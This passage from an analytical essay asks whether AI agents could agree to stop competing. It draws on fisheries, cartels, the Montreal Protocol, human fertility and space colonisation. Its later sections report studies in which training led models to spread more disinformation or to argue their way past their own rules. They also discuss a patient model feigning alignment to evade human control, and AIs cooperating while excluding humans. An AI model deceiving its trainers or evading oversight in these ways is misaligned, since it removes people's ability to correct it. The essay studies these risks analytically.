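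Cartels' bargaining problems are a warning for proposals to bind AI agents with code they can't change. The code would prevent cheating, a problem successful cartels can usually manage anyway, but it might make the terms harder to adjust. The members of a European wax cartel failed to agree on prices at a meeting in February 2005, and Shell applied for amnesty the next month. Durable cartels tend to have ways of handling changes without renegotiating everything, and they also learn from failure. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before forming a cartel in 1894, and a better-organised one formed in 1906 lasted 50 years.

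### The fishers of Alanya

Alanya's system of rotating fishing spots lasted for decades without needing a cartel's secrecy. According to Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), about 100 fishers worked there in small boats. By the early 1970s, they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than ten years working out rules by trial and error.

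The fishers drew lots for starting sites each September, and they didn't have to belong to the cooperative to take part. They spaced the sites so that a net at one wouldn't block fish from reaching the next. Each boat then moved one site a day, east until January and west after that, so everyone got an equal chance at the migrating fish.

The rotation made cheating easy to catch. A fisher whose turn it was at a good site was almost certain to arrive early, so he would find anyone who had taken his place. The others would support him to protect their own turns. The fishers settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse. Nobody had to pay an inspector, because the fisher with the most to lose from a violation was the one who would discover it.

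Any licensed fisher could enter the draw, so the list of sites did more than the licences to prevent crowding. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, an Arizona State University case file, reports 34 sites for 37 boats in 1983. The three crews that drew no site waited for the rotation to reach them. An additional boat therefore made everyone wait slightly more often, but it didn't put more nets in the water at once.

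The fishers had some help from the state. Each year they deposited their agreement with the mayor and the gendarmes, the local military police, although it had little legal force. Çelik and Sağbaş (2020) interviewed fishers in Alanya for *Ortak Malların Yönetilmesi ve Ortakların Trajedisi* and report that powerful local people had claimed the best waters in the 1960s. When other fishers founded the cooperative in 1969, these people refused to join because its rules would end their control. The founders appealed to the gendarmes, who made the holdouts join and follow its rules.

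The lottery fell out of use in the early 2000s because fewer people wanted to fish and there was less to compete for, not because anyone broke it. About 50 active fishers remain, and the cooperative's head told Çelik and Sağbaş that they no longer need strict rules because everyone has accepted the system. That is encouraging, but it's hard to know how much of the peace comes from good habits rather than from having fewer rivals.

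### The nets of Mawelle

Ostrom contrasts Alanya with Mawelle, a village in Sri Lanka where the rules about taking turns worked but the rules about newcomers failed. The fishers there used nets half a mile long, hauled in from the beach. Only two nets fit at a time, so each had a fixed place in a queue. There were three murders and 17 other serious assaults during the two years the anthropologist Paul Alexander lived in the village, but he never saw a dispute about whose turn it was.

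The number of nets nevertheless kept rising. Mawelle could have made good use of 20 to 30. There were 32 in 1933, when a new law forbade any more, but officials didn't enforce it. There were 71 nets by 1945 and 108 by 1966. In 1971 the average net was used only seven times.

The first newcomers were mostly the fishers' own sons. Each net had eight owners, so when there were 20 nets, a man with one share got 1/160 of the catch. If his two sons divided that share, each would get 1/320. If one son kept the share and the other helped to pay for a new net, each would get 1/168. The new net brought in hardly any more fish, so their gain came almost entirely out of the other owners' catch. A pact that gives each new agent a full share creates the same incentive for its members to multiply.

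Most of the fishers understood this and petitioned the government to limit the number of nets. Officials largely stopped the number from growing in 1946, but in the 1960s two faction leaders used their connections with politicians to register 24 new nets. At first, the other fishers kept these out. When the queue reached the last of the old nets, its owners skipped its turn and launched the first net again, so the new nets' turn never came. They did this in two cycles, and the newcomers warned that they would resist another attempt. In the next cycle, in 1966, both sides launched at the same time and a fight broke out at sea. Police came and stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns.

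Mawelle supports the fourth view, that newcomers can bring competition back even when no member cheats. But the fishers there had found a way to exclude newcomers, who needed a stronger power to take their side before they could overcome it. In Alanya, the gendarmes had sided with the cooperative.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments face the same problems on a larger scale. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined. The treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out brings little advantage, and a fund helps poorer members pay for alternatives.

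By the start of 2010, countries were reporting that they had stopped producing CFCs. CFC-11, one of these chemicals, was still leaking from old insulating foam and cooling equipment, but its concentration in the air should have begun to fall faster. Instead, by 2013 it was falling more slowly. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the two main monitoring networks, explains how scientists worked out why.

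In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka announced that emissions of CFC-11 had risen, probably because someone was making the gas again. The evidence came from measurements at 13 remote stations around the world. CFC-11 breaks down in the atmosphere at a roughly known rate, so scientists can calculate global emissions from the concentrations they measure.

Remote stations couldn't locate the source, so another team used two stations in eastern Asia where the air sometimes carried plumes of pollution. The team combined the amount of CFC-11 in each plume with wind records to trace the gas to its origin. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) reported that much of the increase came from the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

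Emissions of two other chemicals helped show that factories were making new CFC-11. It is made from carbon tetrachloride, usually alongside another gas, CFC-12. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China changed in much the same way as those of CFC-11, which would be hard to explain if CFC-11 were only leaking from old foam.

The treaty's members called for action, and China announced new inspections and tougher enforcement. Emissions soon fell, as these estimates in thousands of tonnes a year show:

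| | 2008–2012 | Years of high emissions | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 56 | 70 | 52 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 | 15 | 5 |

Montzka called the episode a major test of the treaty and said the treaty appeared to have passed, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, concluded that the world had probably avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

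The success was incomplete. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall in emissions, and nobody has identified where the rest occurred, because the monitoring stations don't cover the whole world. Emissions in 2019 may still have been up to 24,000 tonnes higher than they should have been. Some of the illegal gas is also trapped in new foam and will escape over the coming years.

The countries' own reports would never have exposed the cheating, since they showed no production. Scientists caught it by measuring something the factories couldn't hide, which they could do without access to the factories or their owners' permission. But the public announcement came about five years after emissions first rose, and world emissions grew by about a quarter in that time. The delay did limited damage because illegal factories don't reproduce.

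Alanya and the Montreal Protocol both made cheating visible to people who had a reason to look for it, and gave potential outsiders a reason to join. Both also relied at some point on a government that could overrule a determined cheat. Long-lived cartels managed without government help, but they had to work hard to monitor their members and keep out new firms. These cases give the hopeful view some support, provided the agents can build similar arrangements before they need them.

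### Why small families might not last

Low birth rates are a different kind of restraint, because nobody agreed to them. People foresaw the burdens of having more children, had contraception, and chose smaller families. Bostrom points out that couples in developed countries often have far fewer children than they could support. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and very few men do.

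The United Nations estimated in 2024 that more than half of the world's countries had fewer than 2.1 children per woman, roughly the number that keeps a population stable without migration. In South Korea the figure was about 0.75. Charles Galton Darwin and Hardin expected this kind of restraint to die out, because the people who practise it leave fewer descendants.

Natural selection can act on differences in human fertility. Bostrom cites research that found genetic influences on how many children people have and large differences between groups. Women with a university education had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling, and Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher fitness than women of other religions. If technology and society stopped changing, he expects people would evolve either a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of birth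 control. Cultural beliefs could make large families more common sooner.

Suppose half of all women have one child and half have three, for an average of two. Three quarters of the next generation will grow up in three-child families, and the average child will come from a family with 2.5 children. If children copied their parents' family size exactly, the average would rise from 2 to 2.5 in one generation. If they resembled their parents only a fifth as strongly, it would rise to 2.1.

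*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2019) added this effect to population forecasts. The United Nations had assumed that birth rates in rich countries would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead treated family size as partly inherited. In their model, birth rates tend to rise and the world's population grows larger than the United Nations expected.

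Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, treated family size as part of a lifestyle that people learn from their parents and others. Their model also predicts a recovery, because lifestyles with more children gradually become more common. But birth rates can stay low if new lifestyles keep appearing quickly. While a habit of having large families is spreading, a new lifestyle may attract the children who would have continued it.

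### When children leave

*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) disputes that a recovery is inevitable. Even if some groups have many children, too few of those children may grow up to want large families. Birth rates are also falling in groups where they have been high.

A group with large families can still shrink if many of its children leave. Suppose couples in one group have three children each and couples in the rest of the population have 1.5. If 60% of the first group's children stay, the rest adopt the smaller family size, and nobody moves the other way, each couple in the first group has only 1.8 children who stay, which isn't enough to replace the parents. The group eventually settles at 20% of a population that shrinks by 10% every generation. Selection still favours large families, but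 only enough to offset the children who leave.

If 85% of the children remain members as adults, each couple has an average of 2.55 who stay. The group then settles at 70% of the population, and the whole population grows by about 28% a generation. The group takes over completely only if every child stays. A group's future therefore depends on its birth rate multiplied by the proportion of children who stay.

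The Amish, a Christian group who avoid much modern technology, commonly have six or so children per family, and about 85% of the children join the church. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College counted about 178,000 Amish in North America in 2000 and about 401,000 in 2024. At that rate, their population doubles about every 20 years and would equal the present population of the United States in about two centuries.

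The number of Haredim, who are strictly observant Orthodox Jews, is also growing rapidly. The Israel Democracy Institute estimated that Israel had about 1.39 million Haredim in 2024, about 14% of its population, and that they had about 6.4 children per woman. Most estimates of the share of children who stay Haredi are above 80%. With families that large, a group can grow even if only a little over a third of its children stay, so the first objection from Arenberg and colleagues doesn't currently apply to either group.

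Their other objection is more serious. The Haredi birth rate was about 7.5 children per woman in the early 2000s. If it kept falling at the same pace and 85% of children stayed, the group would stop replacing itself in about 70 years. The Hutterites, a Christian group, had about nine children per woman in the 1950s study that Bostrom cites, but their families have since become much smaller. Growth also changes a group's circumstances. The Amish can avoid many modern jobs while other people do them, but this would be harder if nearly everyone were Amish.

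On this evidence, selection is more likely to act through a few insular groups than through a general return to large families. Neither has happened yet on a large scale. Birth rates in most countries have been low for only a few generations, which is too short to tell whether they can stay low indefinitely.

### From people to programs

AI agents would face some of the same incentives. A cartel's high prices attract new firms, and a village that leaves fish in the sea attracts people from elsewhere to fish there. Agents that agree to leave some computers and energy unused would likewise leave them for a newcomer to take, and anyone who ignored the pact would gain more the better it worked.

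The most obvious difference is speed. Bostrom notes that a couple can have only about one child a year, and that the child then needs about 15 years to mature. A digital mind could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would start work as an adult. The Amish would need 200 years to grow about 850-fold and match the present American population. A program whose copies doubled every week could grow as much in under ten weeks if it had enough computers. Such agents would have to discover violations of a pact much faster than the Montreal Protocol's members, who took five years, and settle on rules much faster than the fishers of Alanya, who experimented for ten.

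Inheriting values more accurately could be just as important, and it helps both sides. Human pacts have to survive changes of leadership and generations of heirs. If an agent could copy its values accurately, it could pass a commitment to limit copying unchanged to every copy.

But human birth rates stay low partly because children don't always inherit their parents' values. In the example where 60% of children stay, people with small families remain the majority only because they recruit other people's children. If a program that valued growth made perfect copies, none of them would leave, and restrained agents would become a steadily smaller share of the population unless they could change those copies or stop them. The human record therefore probably understates how completely selection could act on AI agents that nobody restrains.

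AI agents might be easier to inspect than firms. Members of a cartel can't examine a rival's intentions, so they have to guess whether it has cheated. AI agents might be able to show each other their code, though today's neural networks are too hard to understand for this to reveal much. Members of a pact could also monitor the chips and electricity that agents need to multiply, much as scientists detected CFC-11 emissions by measuring gas in the air, without having to know what anyone intended. They would need to cover almost every computer, because an agent that copied itself onto unmonitored machines could go undetected, as some CFC-11 factories have.

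## How much selection happens before agreement is possible

Agents that agree to stop competing will preserve the values they have at that point, which may not be the values they started with. Eli Tyre made this argument in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, answering the question *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* He would be moderately surprised if superintelligent agents never learned to coordinate, because burning up the universe's resources in a race "just seems kind of dumb". But he expects AI systems to build many generations of successors before then. Some systems will care a little more about humans than others do, and some will be more careful about creating new AIs. Those that are best at seizing resources and that build successors like themselves will multiply.

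Tyre says a powerful AI could spare humanity out of a very slight concern for people only if at least some early systems had that concern and their descendants learned to coordinate before selection removed it. A pact reached after that point could therefore work for the agents that signed it without protecting humans.

### Can patience protect a small kindness?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that competition might not remove such a value. An AI that cares mostly about long-run power will do whatever it must to keep that power, even if it also cares slightly about humans. This argument applies the strategy-stealing assumption to an agent whose good values are only a tiny part of what it wants.

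Greenblatt made an exception for an all-out race. If AIs produced so much energy that the waste heat boiled the oceans, keeping people alive would require enormous shelters. If an AI devoted only a millionth or a billionth of its resources to kindness, that share might be too small to build them. He was fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before the race reached that point.

Another commenter objected that agents built for the long run often die out, because an agent that doesn't survive the short run never gets the long-run benefits. Greenblatt answered that an agent able to understand this would protect its short-term survival in order to pursue its long-term aims. That seems right for a competent planner. Suppose two agents must each win a contract this month to pay for their computers, and one wants to save 5% of its budget for later. If saving would make it lose the contract,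 it can spend everything, as its rival does. It makes no progress towards its long-term aims that month, but it survives and still has those aims.

Tyre's own reply is harder to answer. He had already accepted that very patient agents could put off acting on their values, but he doubts that the earliest systems will be that patient. An agent can stay competitive by planning well, whatever it wants, or by wanting things that happen to help it multiply, so selection can favour either trait. Tyre expects early systems to be roughly as short-sighted and inconsistent as people. If so, selection would at first act mostly on what they want, and planning ability would matter more later. Patience would then do little to protect a small degree of kindness during the early period.

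### What a value costs

How much of a value survives depends on what it costs and how many generations pass before the competition stops. Suppose agents that hold some value grow slightly more slowly than otherwise identical agents that don't. By the growth rule, a constant cost of s per generation multiplies their relative standing (their resources divided by their rivals') by e^(−sT) over T generations:

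| Cost per generation | Standing left after 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically nothing |

If agents with a certain value reproduce 1% less per generation than agents without it, the ratio of the first group to the second halves in about 69 generations. If the difference is one millionth, halving takes about 693,000 generations. Sixty-nine generations would take about 17 years if developers replaced their models every three months, and about ten weeks if agents built a new generation of successors every day.

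If holding the value puts agents at a 1% disadvantage each generation, their share of resources falls from 99% to less than half a percent after 1,000 generations. Selection could not reduce the value's share if every agent held it and no exceptions ever appeared, but Tyre expects early AIs to vary widely.

Christiano, whose comments opened the discussion, thinks humans would collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to respecting the wishes of weaker creatures, and he regards the selection pressure against so small a kindness as trivial. The table supports him. A millionth could also be a large amount. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI civilisation that used all the Sun's energy and gave up a millionth of it would give up about 2,000 times what Earth now receives.

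Another answer in the discussion argues that kindness would take a much larger share of the AIs' resources at first, when humanity is largest relative to them. But if protecting humans takes a fixed amount each generation, that amount matters less as an agent grows. If it is 1% of the agent's resources in the first generation, and those resources double each generation, the agent ends up about 2% behind a rival that used no resources this way. The danger is that the amount needed could grow with the economy, as it would in Greenblatt's example of the boiling oceans.

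The disadvantage a value causes also depends on what decides which AI systems spread, so it can be larger or smaller than the share of resources the value uses up. An agent that is 1% worse than the best one may not sell at all if every company buys only the best agent for a job, but it may lose no sales if buyers can't tell the difference.

### What selects AI systems now

The most obvious pressure at present is training. In gradient descent, the standard method, a program repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score on a training objective. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare this to the growth of a single organism. They compare developers', consumers' and regulators' choices about which models to use, copy or ban to the forces that determine which organisms survive. They suggest that the replacement of models by developers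 and users, based on performance after release, could become more important in future.

They also warn that if developers reward a system for doing better than other agents, one agent's loss becomes another's gain, and training could favour aggression, deception or spite. People evolved some of these traits under similar conditions.

Training can work much faster than competition between agents. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In one method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

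After that kind of training, one of the models, Qwen, beat its earlier version in about 57.5% of social media contests. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in one round of training, although it was instructed to stay truthful. Under the growth rule, a type with a 1% advantage would need about 109 generations to increase its share by the same amount.

Those rates are still low, and the other model, Llama, posted less disinformation after training. But misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct. Simulated audiences did most of the judging, though in a test with real people, the trained Llama's sales pitches won 520 of 925 comparisons. The audiences chose what appealed to them, and nobody in the experiment asked for dishonesty. The users in the simulations by Willis and colleagues similarly copied whatever earned more.

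Selection can also protect good conduct if the environment rewards it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine a population of copies of one agent. In 80% of generations, only copies that complete their task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only copies that follow a rule of conduct do. Every copy faces the same conditions in a given generation, so a population that always puts the task first dies out in the first generation that requires following the rule. Long-run growth is fastest when 80% of copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule. If each successful copy leaves two descendants, such a population grows by about 21% a generation on average.

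But if the environment rewards only completing the task, the same model predicts that agents that put the task first will win. A company that tests its agents only on finished work would therefore select against scruples, even if it didn't mean to. An agreement among the AIs wouldn't stop this unless it also covered the company, because a developer can change an agent's values without involving any rival agent.

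### How firmly models hold their values

Values that a model acquires early can be durable. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models about topics such as immigration and abortion at many points during training. Most of the change in the models' answers came when they first learned to imitate example answers. In one case, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first 9% of that stage.

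A later stage, which taught models to prefer some answers to others, usually changed them little because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer differ in their values, this stage could change the models too.

Models can also pass values on to their successors. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a lean towards the opinions of people with one party affiliation, religion or level of education. They had each model answer 5,000 questions about common sense, general knowledge or mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the same lean in every combination tested, even though the questions didn't ask for opinions and some of the smaller models came from different developers. This is the inheritance that Lewontin's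 account of selection requires. A developer could pass values on this way without knowing it.

Training on an unrelated subject can weaken a model's values by accident. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained models on 60,000 pieces of educational material about chemistry. All the models then did worse on tests of their values, but those that had learned the values from the beginning of training stayed ahead. Mixing in 3,000 examples from the earlier safety training, which added 5% to the training data, restored most of what they had lost. Nothing in the chemistry material rewarded bad values, so values can fade even when training doesn't penalize them, and keeping them may require regular refreshers.

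Good early training also limits how far damage spreads. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares two models that were trained to give bad health advice, one of which had previously been rewarded for a range of beneficial traits. Both gave worse health advice afterwards. On a broader set of questions about values, the score of the model with the earlier training fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other model.

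Values hold up much less well when training directly rewards breaking them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a model five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests of that kind, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps, the two models gave harmful answers at about the same rate.

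Rewarding the model for following its rules on other questions slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. A version that had never learned the rule against harm resisted about as well as the others, so the rule seems to have given little protection. Giving the model reasons for its rules also made little difference. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models that had learned rules argued that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One of the models that had learned rules called a makeshift knife "just a small weapon". A model can apparently keep professing a value after training has stopped it from acting on it.

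Agents that modify themselves might avoid this kind of training, but self-modification has its own risks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety training can decay as agents update their own models, memories, tools and workflows, even when they use leading models.

Brennan and colleagues illustrate how long good conduct might last with a learning agent that counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice. If the agent has seen good conduct rewarded 1,000 times in some situation and then enters an environment that rewards only the task, it needs about 1,000 experiences there before it is as likely to break the rule as to follow it. But after 100, it already breaks the rule about 9% of the time. If it remembers only its last 200 experiences, it forgets its earlier lessons completely after 200 new ones. Large language models don't keep such counts, but the example shows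 why a value can be hard to reverse and still fail often enough to matter.

This evidence supports Tyre's worry about the early period. Today's models mostly don't protect their values by planning ahead, and a few dozen training steps can do what would take slow competition many generations. A more patient model might behave as its trainers wanted while keeping its own aims, but it would then be evading human control. The evidence also supports Christiano's argument in one respect, since values that training doesn't oppose often survive at least in part.

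### When means become ends

Long competition might also change what agents want by turning means into ends. An agent that wants resources in order to make people happy has to keep working out how the resources will help, while an agent that wants resources for their own sake can skip that step. If skipping it gives a 0.1% advantage per generation, the first agent keeps only 37% of its relative standing after 1,000 generations. Carlsmith fears that small advantages of this kind could gradually produce agents with locust values.

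The same process can produce much more attractive values. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a December 2025 talk, argues that competition gave people their kindness, friendship and sense of justice. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't, and anger at cheats helped keep the groups together. People couldn't calculate the consequences of every possible theft, so they adopted a general rule against stealing and came to value honesty for its own sake.

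This worked among people who had roughly equal power, could gain from working together, remembered one another's behaviour, could communicate, and couldn't calculate everything. AIs may not meet these conditions. If one became far stronger than the rest, it would have less reason to cooperate. If AIs could read each other's minds, they might cooperate without needing a sense of honour. And an AI with enough computing power could work out in each case whether cheating would benefit it, so it would never need to turn a useful rule into a value.

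Agents are most likely to start valuing something useful as an end in itself while they are too limited to plan everything, and Tyre expects selection to act mainly on values during that same period. What they come to value would depend on what was useful at the time. They could come to value cooperation if they dealt often with equals, or growth if they were racing to outgrow everyone else.

A commenter on the forum version of the talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, disputes the hopeful half of this. They argue that evolution could have produced tool-using social animals in many ways, with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. This is a fair objection to expecting human values in particular, but a weaker one to expecting some form of cooperation, which has evolved many times.

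AIs could cooperate with each other without including humans, who may have little to offer them. Christiano's best evidence that AIs might include humans anyway is that people care a little about animals too weak to do anything for them. He concedes that evolution shaped people while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. He agrees that AIs will eventually lose any such kindness if that training continues long enough in situations where kindness is a serious liability.

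Experiments haven't yet shown whether AI systems come to pursue means as ends in themselves. El and Zou measured only what their models wrote, so their results can't distinguish a model that has come to want attention from one that has learned how to attract it. An experiment could test this by making attention useless for the task and checking whether the model still seeks it.

### Whose values would a pact keep?

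An early pact would preserve the values of whichever AI systems were powerful enough to join it. Those values would come partly from people, but some people would have more influence than others. Liu and colleagues found that when most of the opinions in the training material came from one group, models asked for a direct answer favoured that group even more than the material did. Letting the models reason first removed most of this exaggeration, but they still favoured that group. Developers' and paying customers' preferences would also count for more than everyone else's.

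A later pact would preserve values that had gone through more competition, so humans have a reason to want an agreement early, while they still own the computers and can retrain the systems that run on them. But early AIs may not yet be able to make promises that anyone can check. By the time they can, people may have little left to bargain with, and Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify a superintelligence's promises even then. People's best chance of taking part may be through AI systems that reliably represent them, but those systems would have to stay loyal through the same period of selection.

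If humans weren't party to the pact, they would depend on whatever kindness the AIs still had. A merger that gave every member's goals their due weight could preserve that kindness. Suppose AIs that together hold 1% of the resources would each devote a millionth of their share to humans. The merged agent would then devote one part in a hundred million of all the resources to humans. That fraction of the Sun's energy is about 20 times what reaches Earth.

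One commenter suggested that coordination might preserve less kindness than competition would. Without a pact, some agents might keep small leftover values, such as kindness, that nobody had bothered to remove. Agents designing a joint successor would have to decide what to include, and might leave those values out.

The AI researcher Nate Soares replied to Christiano that there are many ways to care about what weaker creatures want, and that most of them might turn out badly for humans. For example, an AI could set aside a trillionth of its resources to grant people's wishes, but perhaps only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. People could explain which kind of help they wanted if they took part in the negotiations, but otherwise they would have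 to accept the AIs' interpretation.

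## Distance, defence and rivals beyond the reach of an agreement

Members of a pact on Earth can watch one another, respond to a breach within days and deny computers and energy to newcomers. If members live around different stars, news of a breach takes years to arrive and a response takes years more. Meanwhile, the defector can live on unclaimed resources. Expansion into space is therefore the hardest test of any agreement to stop competing, although the same distances might protect people who never made such an agreement.

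### The race for empty star systems

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled colonists spreading outwards with no authority over them. They send out "seeds", craft that land at an "oasis", a resource-rich place such as a star system, then build a colony and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to enforce a claim to a place nobody has reached. Colonists therefore race for each empty oasis, and the winner gains the means to race for the next.

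Over many generations, the race selects for speed. Suppose each colony at the front of the wave founds two more on average. Some colonists could pull ahead by building fewer but faster seeds, as long as each colony still founded slightly more than one other on average. Their descendants would become the new front until others overtook them in the same way. Speeds would stop rising only when going any faster would mean dying out. At that point, each colony at the front would found just one successor on average, however many seeds it launched.

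Colonists at the front would also put a lot of resources into making tougher seeds. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, a seed with half the risk per light-year has a one-in-a-million chance. Halving the risk again raises the chance to one in a thousand. A colonist would therefore do equally well with a trillion plain seeds, a million tougher ones or a thousand of the toughest.

The race uses up whatever colonists can quickly turn into seeds. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Much of a star's light and mass might be left over, because collecting it would take too long. But colonists who fell behind would still want what their ancestors wanted, so they would hurry after the front instead of staying to use what was left.

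*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes a colonization wave that could leave living settlements behind it. If colonists at the front sometimes dropped off a few settlers, selection would work only weakly against the habit, and the settlers could develop their oases and repel latecomers indefinitely. Their values would depend largely on how the fastest colonists happened to behave. Selection could then be fierce at the frontier and weak behind it, where most of the settled universe would eventually be. This is better than universal racing, but nobody would have chosen it. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

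The strength of the selection depends on how many stops the colonists make. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that races of the kind Hanson describes involve short hops and many generations, whereas long-range probes would need few. Suppose a value slows its holders by 0.1% a generation. Crossing the Milky Way, about 100,000 light-years wide, in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations. By the growth rule, the holders would end with 0.005% of their original standing relative to their rivals. If they crossed in one hop, they would keep 99.9%.

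Everyone except a Locust would gain from an agreement to go slower. Hanson's 1998 model leaves out property rights and coordination between colonies, so it describes what a pact would have to prevent.

### A breach 25 light-years away

Suppose a pact forbids unapproved probes, and a colony 25 light-years from Earth launches some anyway, directly away from Earth at 90% of the speed of light. Earth sees the launch 25 years later, when the probes are already 47.5 light-years away. Pursuers travelling at 99% of the speed of light would need another 528 years to catch the probes if the probes kept the same course and speed. If both had the same top speed, the pursuers might never catch up. Earth could punish the colony about 50 years after the offence, but that would not stop the probes.

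In the 2008 essay, Hanson argues that a central power has limited time to prevent this. While the economy near Earth is growing and innovating rapidly, a later fleet can be rich and advanced enough to overrun early defectors. Once progress slows, colonists who are far enough ahead can ignore threats and rewards from home, so a pact would have to bind them before then.

Delay also weakens agreements that rely on retaliation. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a hypothetical trade between someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy, each of whom promises to use some resources as the other wishes. If the partner in Andromeda cheats, the one on Earth may keep his side of the bargain for 2 million years before finding out. If an aggressor conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may each prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to someone else.

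The essay cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a nineteenth-century ship took from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, about 17 times as long. Nobody knows how quickly cohesion weakens as the delay grows, and AI agents that copied their values accurately might tolerate longer delays than imperial governors did.

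### Why a world government might ban colonies

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that a world government would have good reason to forbid interstellar colonies. He imagines a strong government, a few centuries from now, that manages economic competition, population growth and value drift. An independent colony could drop those controls. Its population could explode, its values could drift and its industries could outcompete those at home. The government could try to rule its colonies closely, but a single lasting failure could undo its success everywhere else, and the risk would grow with the number of colonies and their distance. Hanson therefore expects the government to be strongly tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable limit.

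A commenter on the essay considers sending a governor and a garrison to each colony. Reinforcements would take generations to arrive, so the garrison would have little reason to obey a distant capital. Another commenter doubts that a ban could hold, since thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea. Launching an interstellar probe presumably takes far more equipment than crossing a border, which would make it easier to detect. But a ban has to work for as long as anyone can build a probe, and the equipment may become small and cheap.

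Other plans would use the resources of space without creating independent rivals. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* suggests sending machines that only collect energy, or installing the same AI in every star system so that they all do much the same thing. A central system could send updates to keep the AIs alike, but the essay warns that this system would be a dangerous single point of failure. Distant copies could also diverge between updates as they learned different things.

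### An enforcer on every ship

Forethought proposes that every probe sent to settle space carry a superintelligent AI "nightwatchman", named after Robert Nozick's idea of a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The AI would stay stronger than anyone else in the colony. It would enforce limits on wasteful racing and stop probes from leaving without a copy of itself, but otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves. People in different galaxies could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between them.

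This avoids the delay because the enforcer is already there when someone breaks the rules. But the nightwatchmen may not be reliable enough. Suppose people settle 100 billion star systems, and each nightwatchman independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing in any century. The chance of at least one failure would be about 10% in the first century and 63% over a thousand years. Neighbouring systems might be able to contain a failure deep inside settled territory, since they would have nightwatchmen and defences of their own, but a failure at the frontier could restart the race.

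If the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could disable or corrupt them all. Using several designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Forethought also warns that the rules might be bad and hard to change, and that enforcing them would require extensive surveillance. The essay supports the plan only if there are strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow code. Nobody can give such guarantees today, and the plan fails if someone launches a capable probe before the nightwatchmen are ready.

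Neighbouring civilisations could instead agree on a limit to how much each may own, and act together against any that exceeds it. Each would have a reason to do so, because a dominant neighbour would threaten it. But *What to do in a vulnerable universe* points out that a few of them could reject the limit and pool their resources, and that this becomes likely when there are billions of civilisations with different values.

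### Islands in the ocean and in space

Assadi considers the opposite possibility, that distance makes a pact unnecessary. While the sea kept farmers away from the Andaman Islands, the foragers there didn't need to persuade the farmers to stop competing, or even to know that farmers existed. Some of the islanders still live by foraging.

The islanders' safety depended on the limits of other people's technology, and better ships ended it even though the islanders hadn't changed. A remote colony could be in the same position if its neighbours were still learning how to travel or fight over long distances. Its isolation would be more dependable once technology had levelled off, as Hanson assumes for his frontier.

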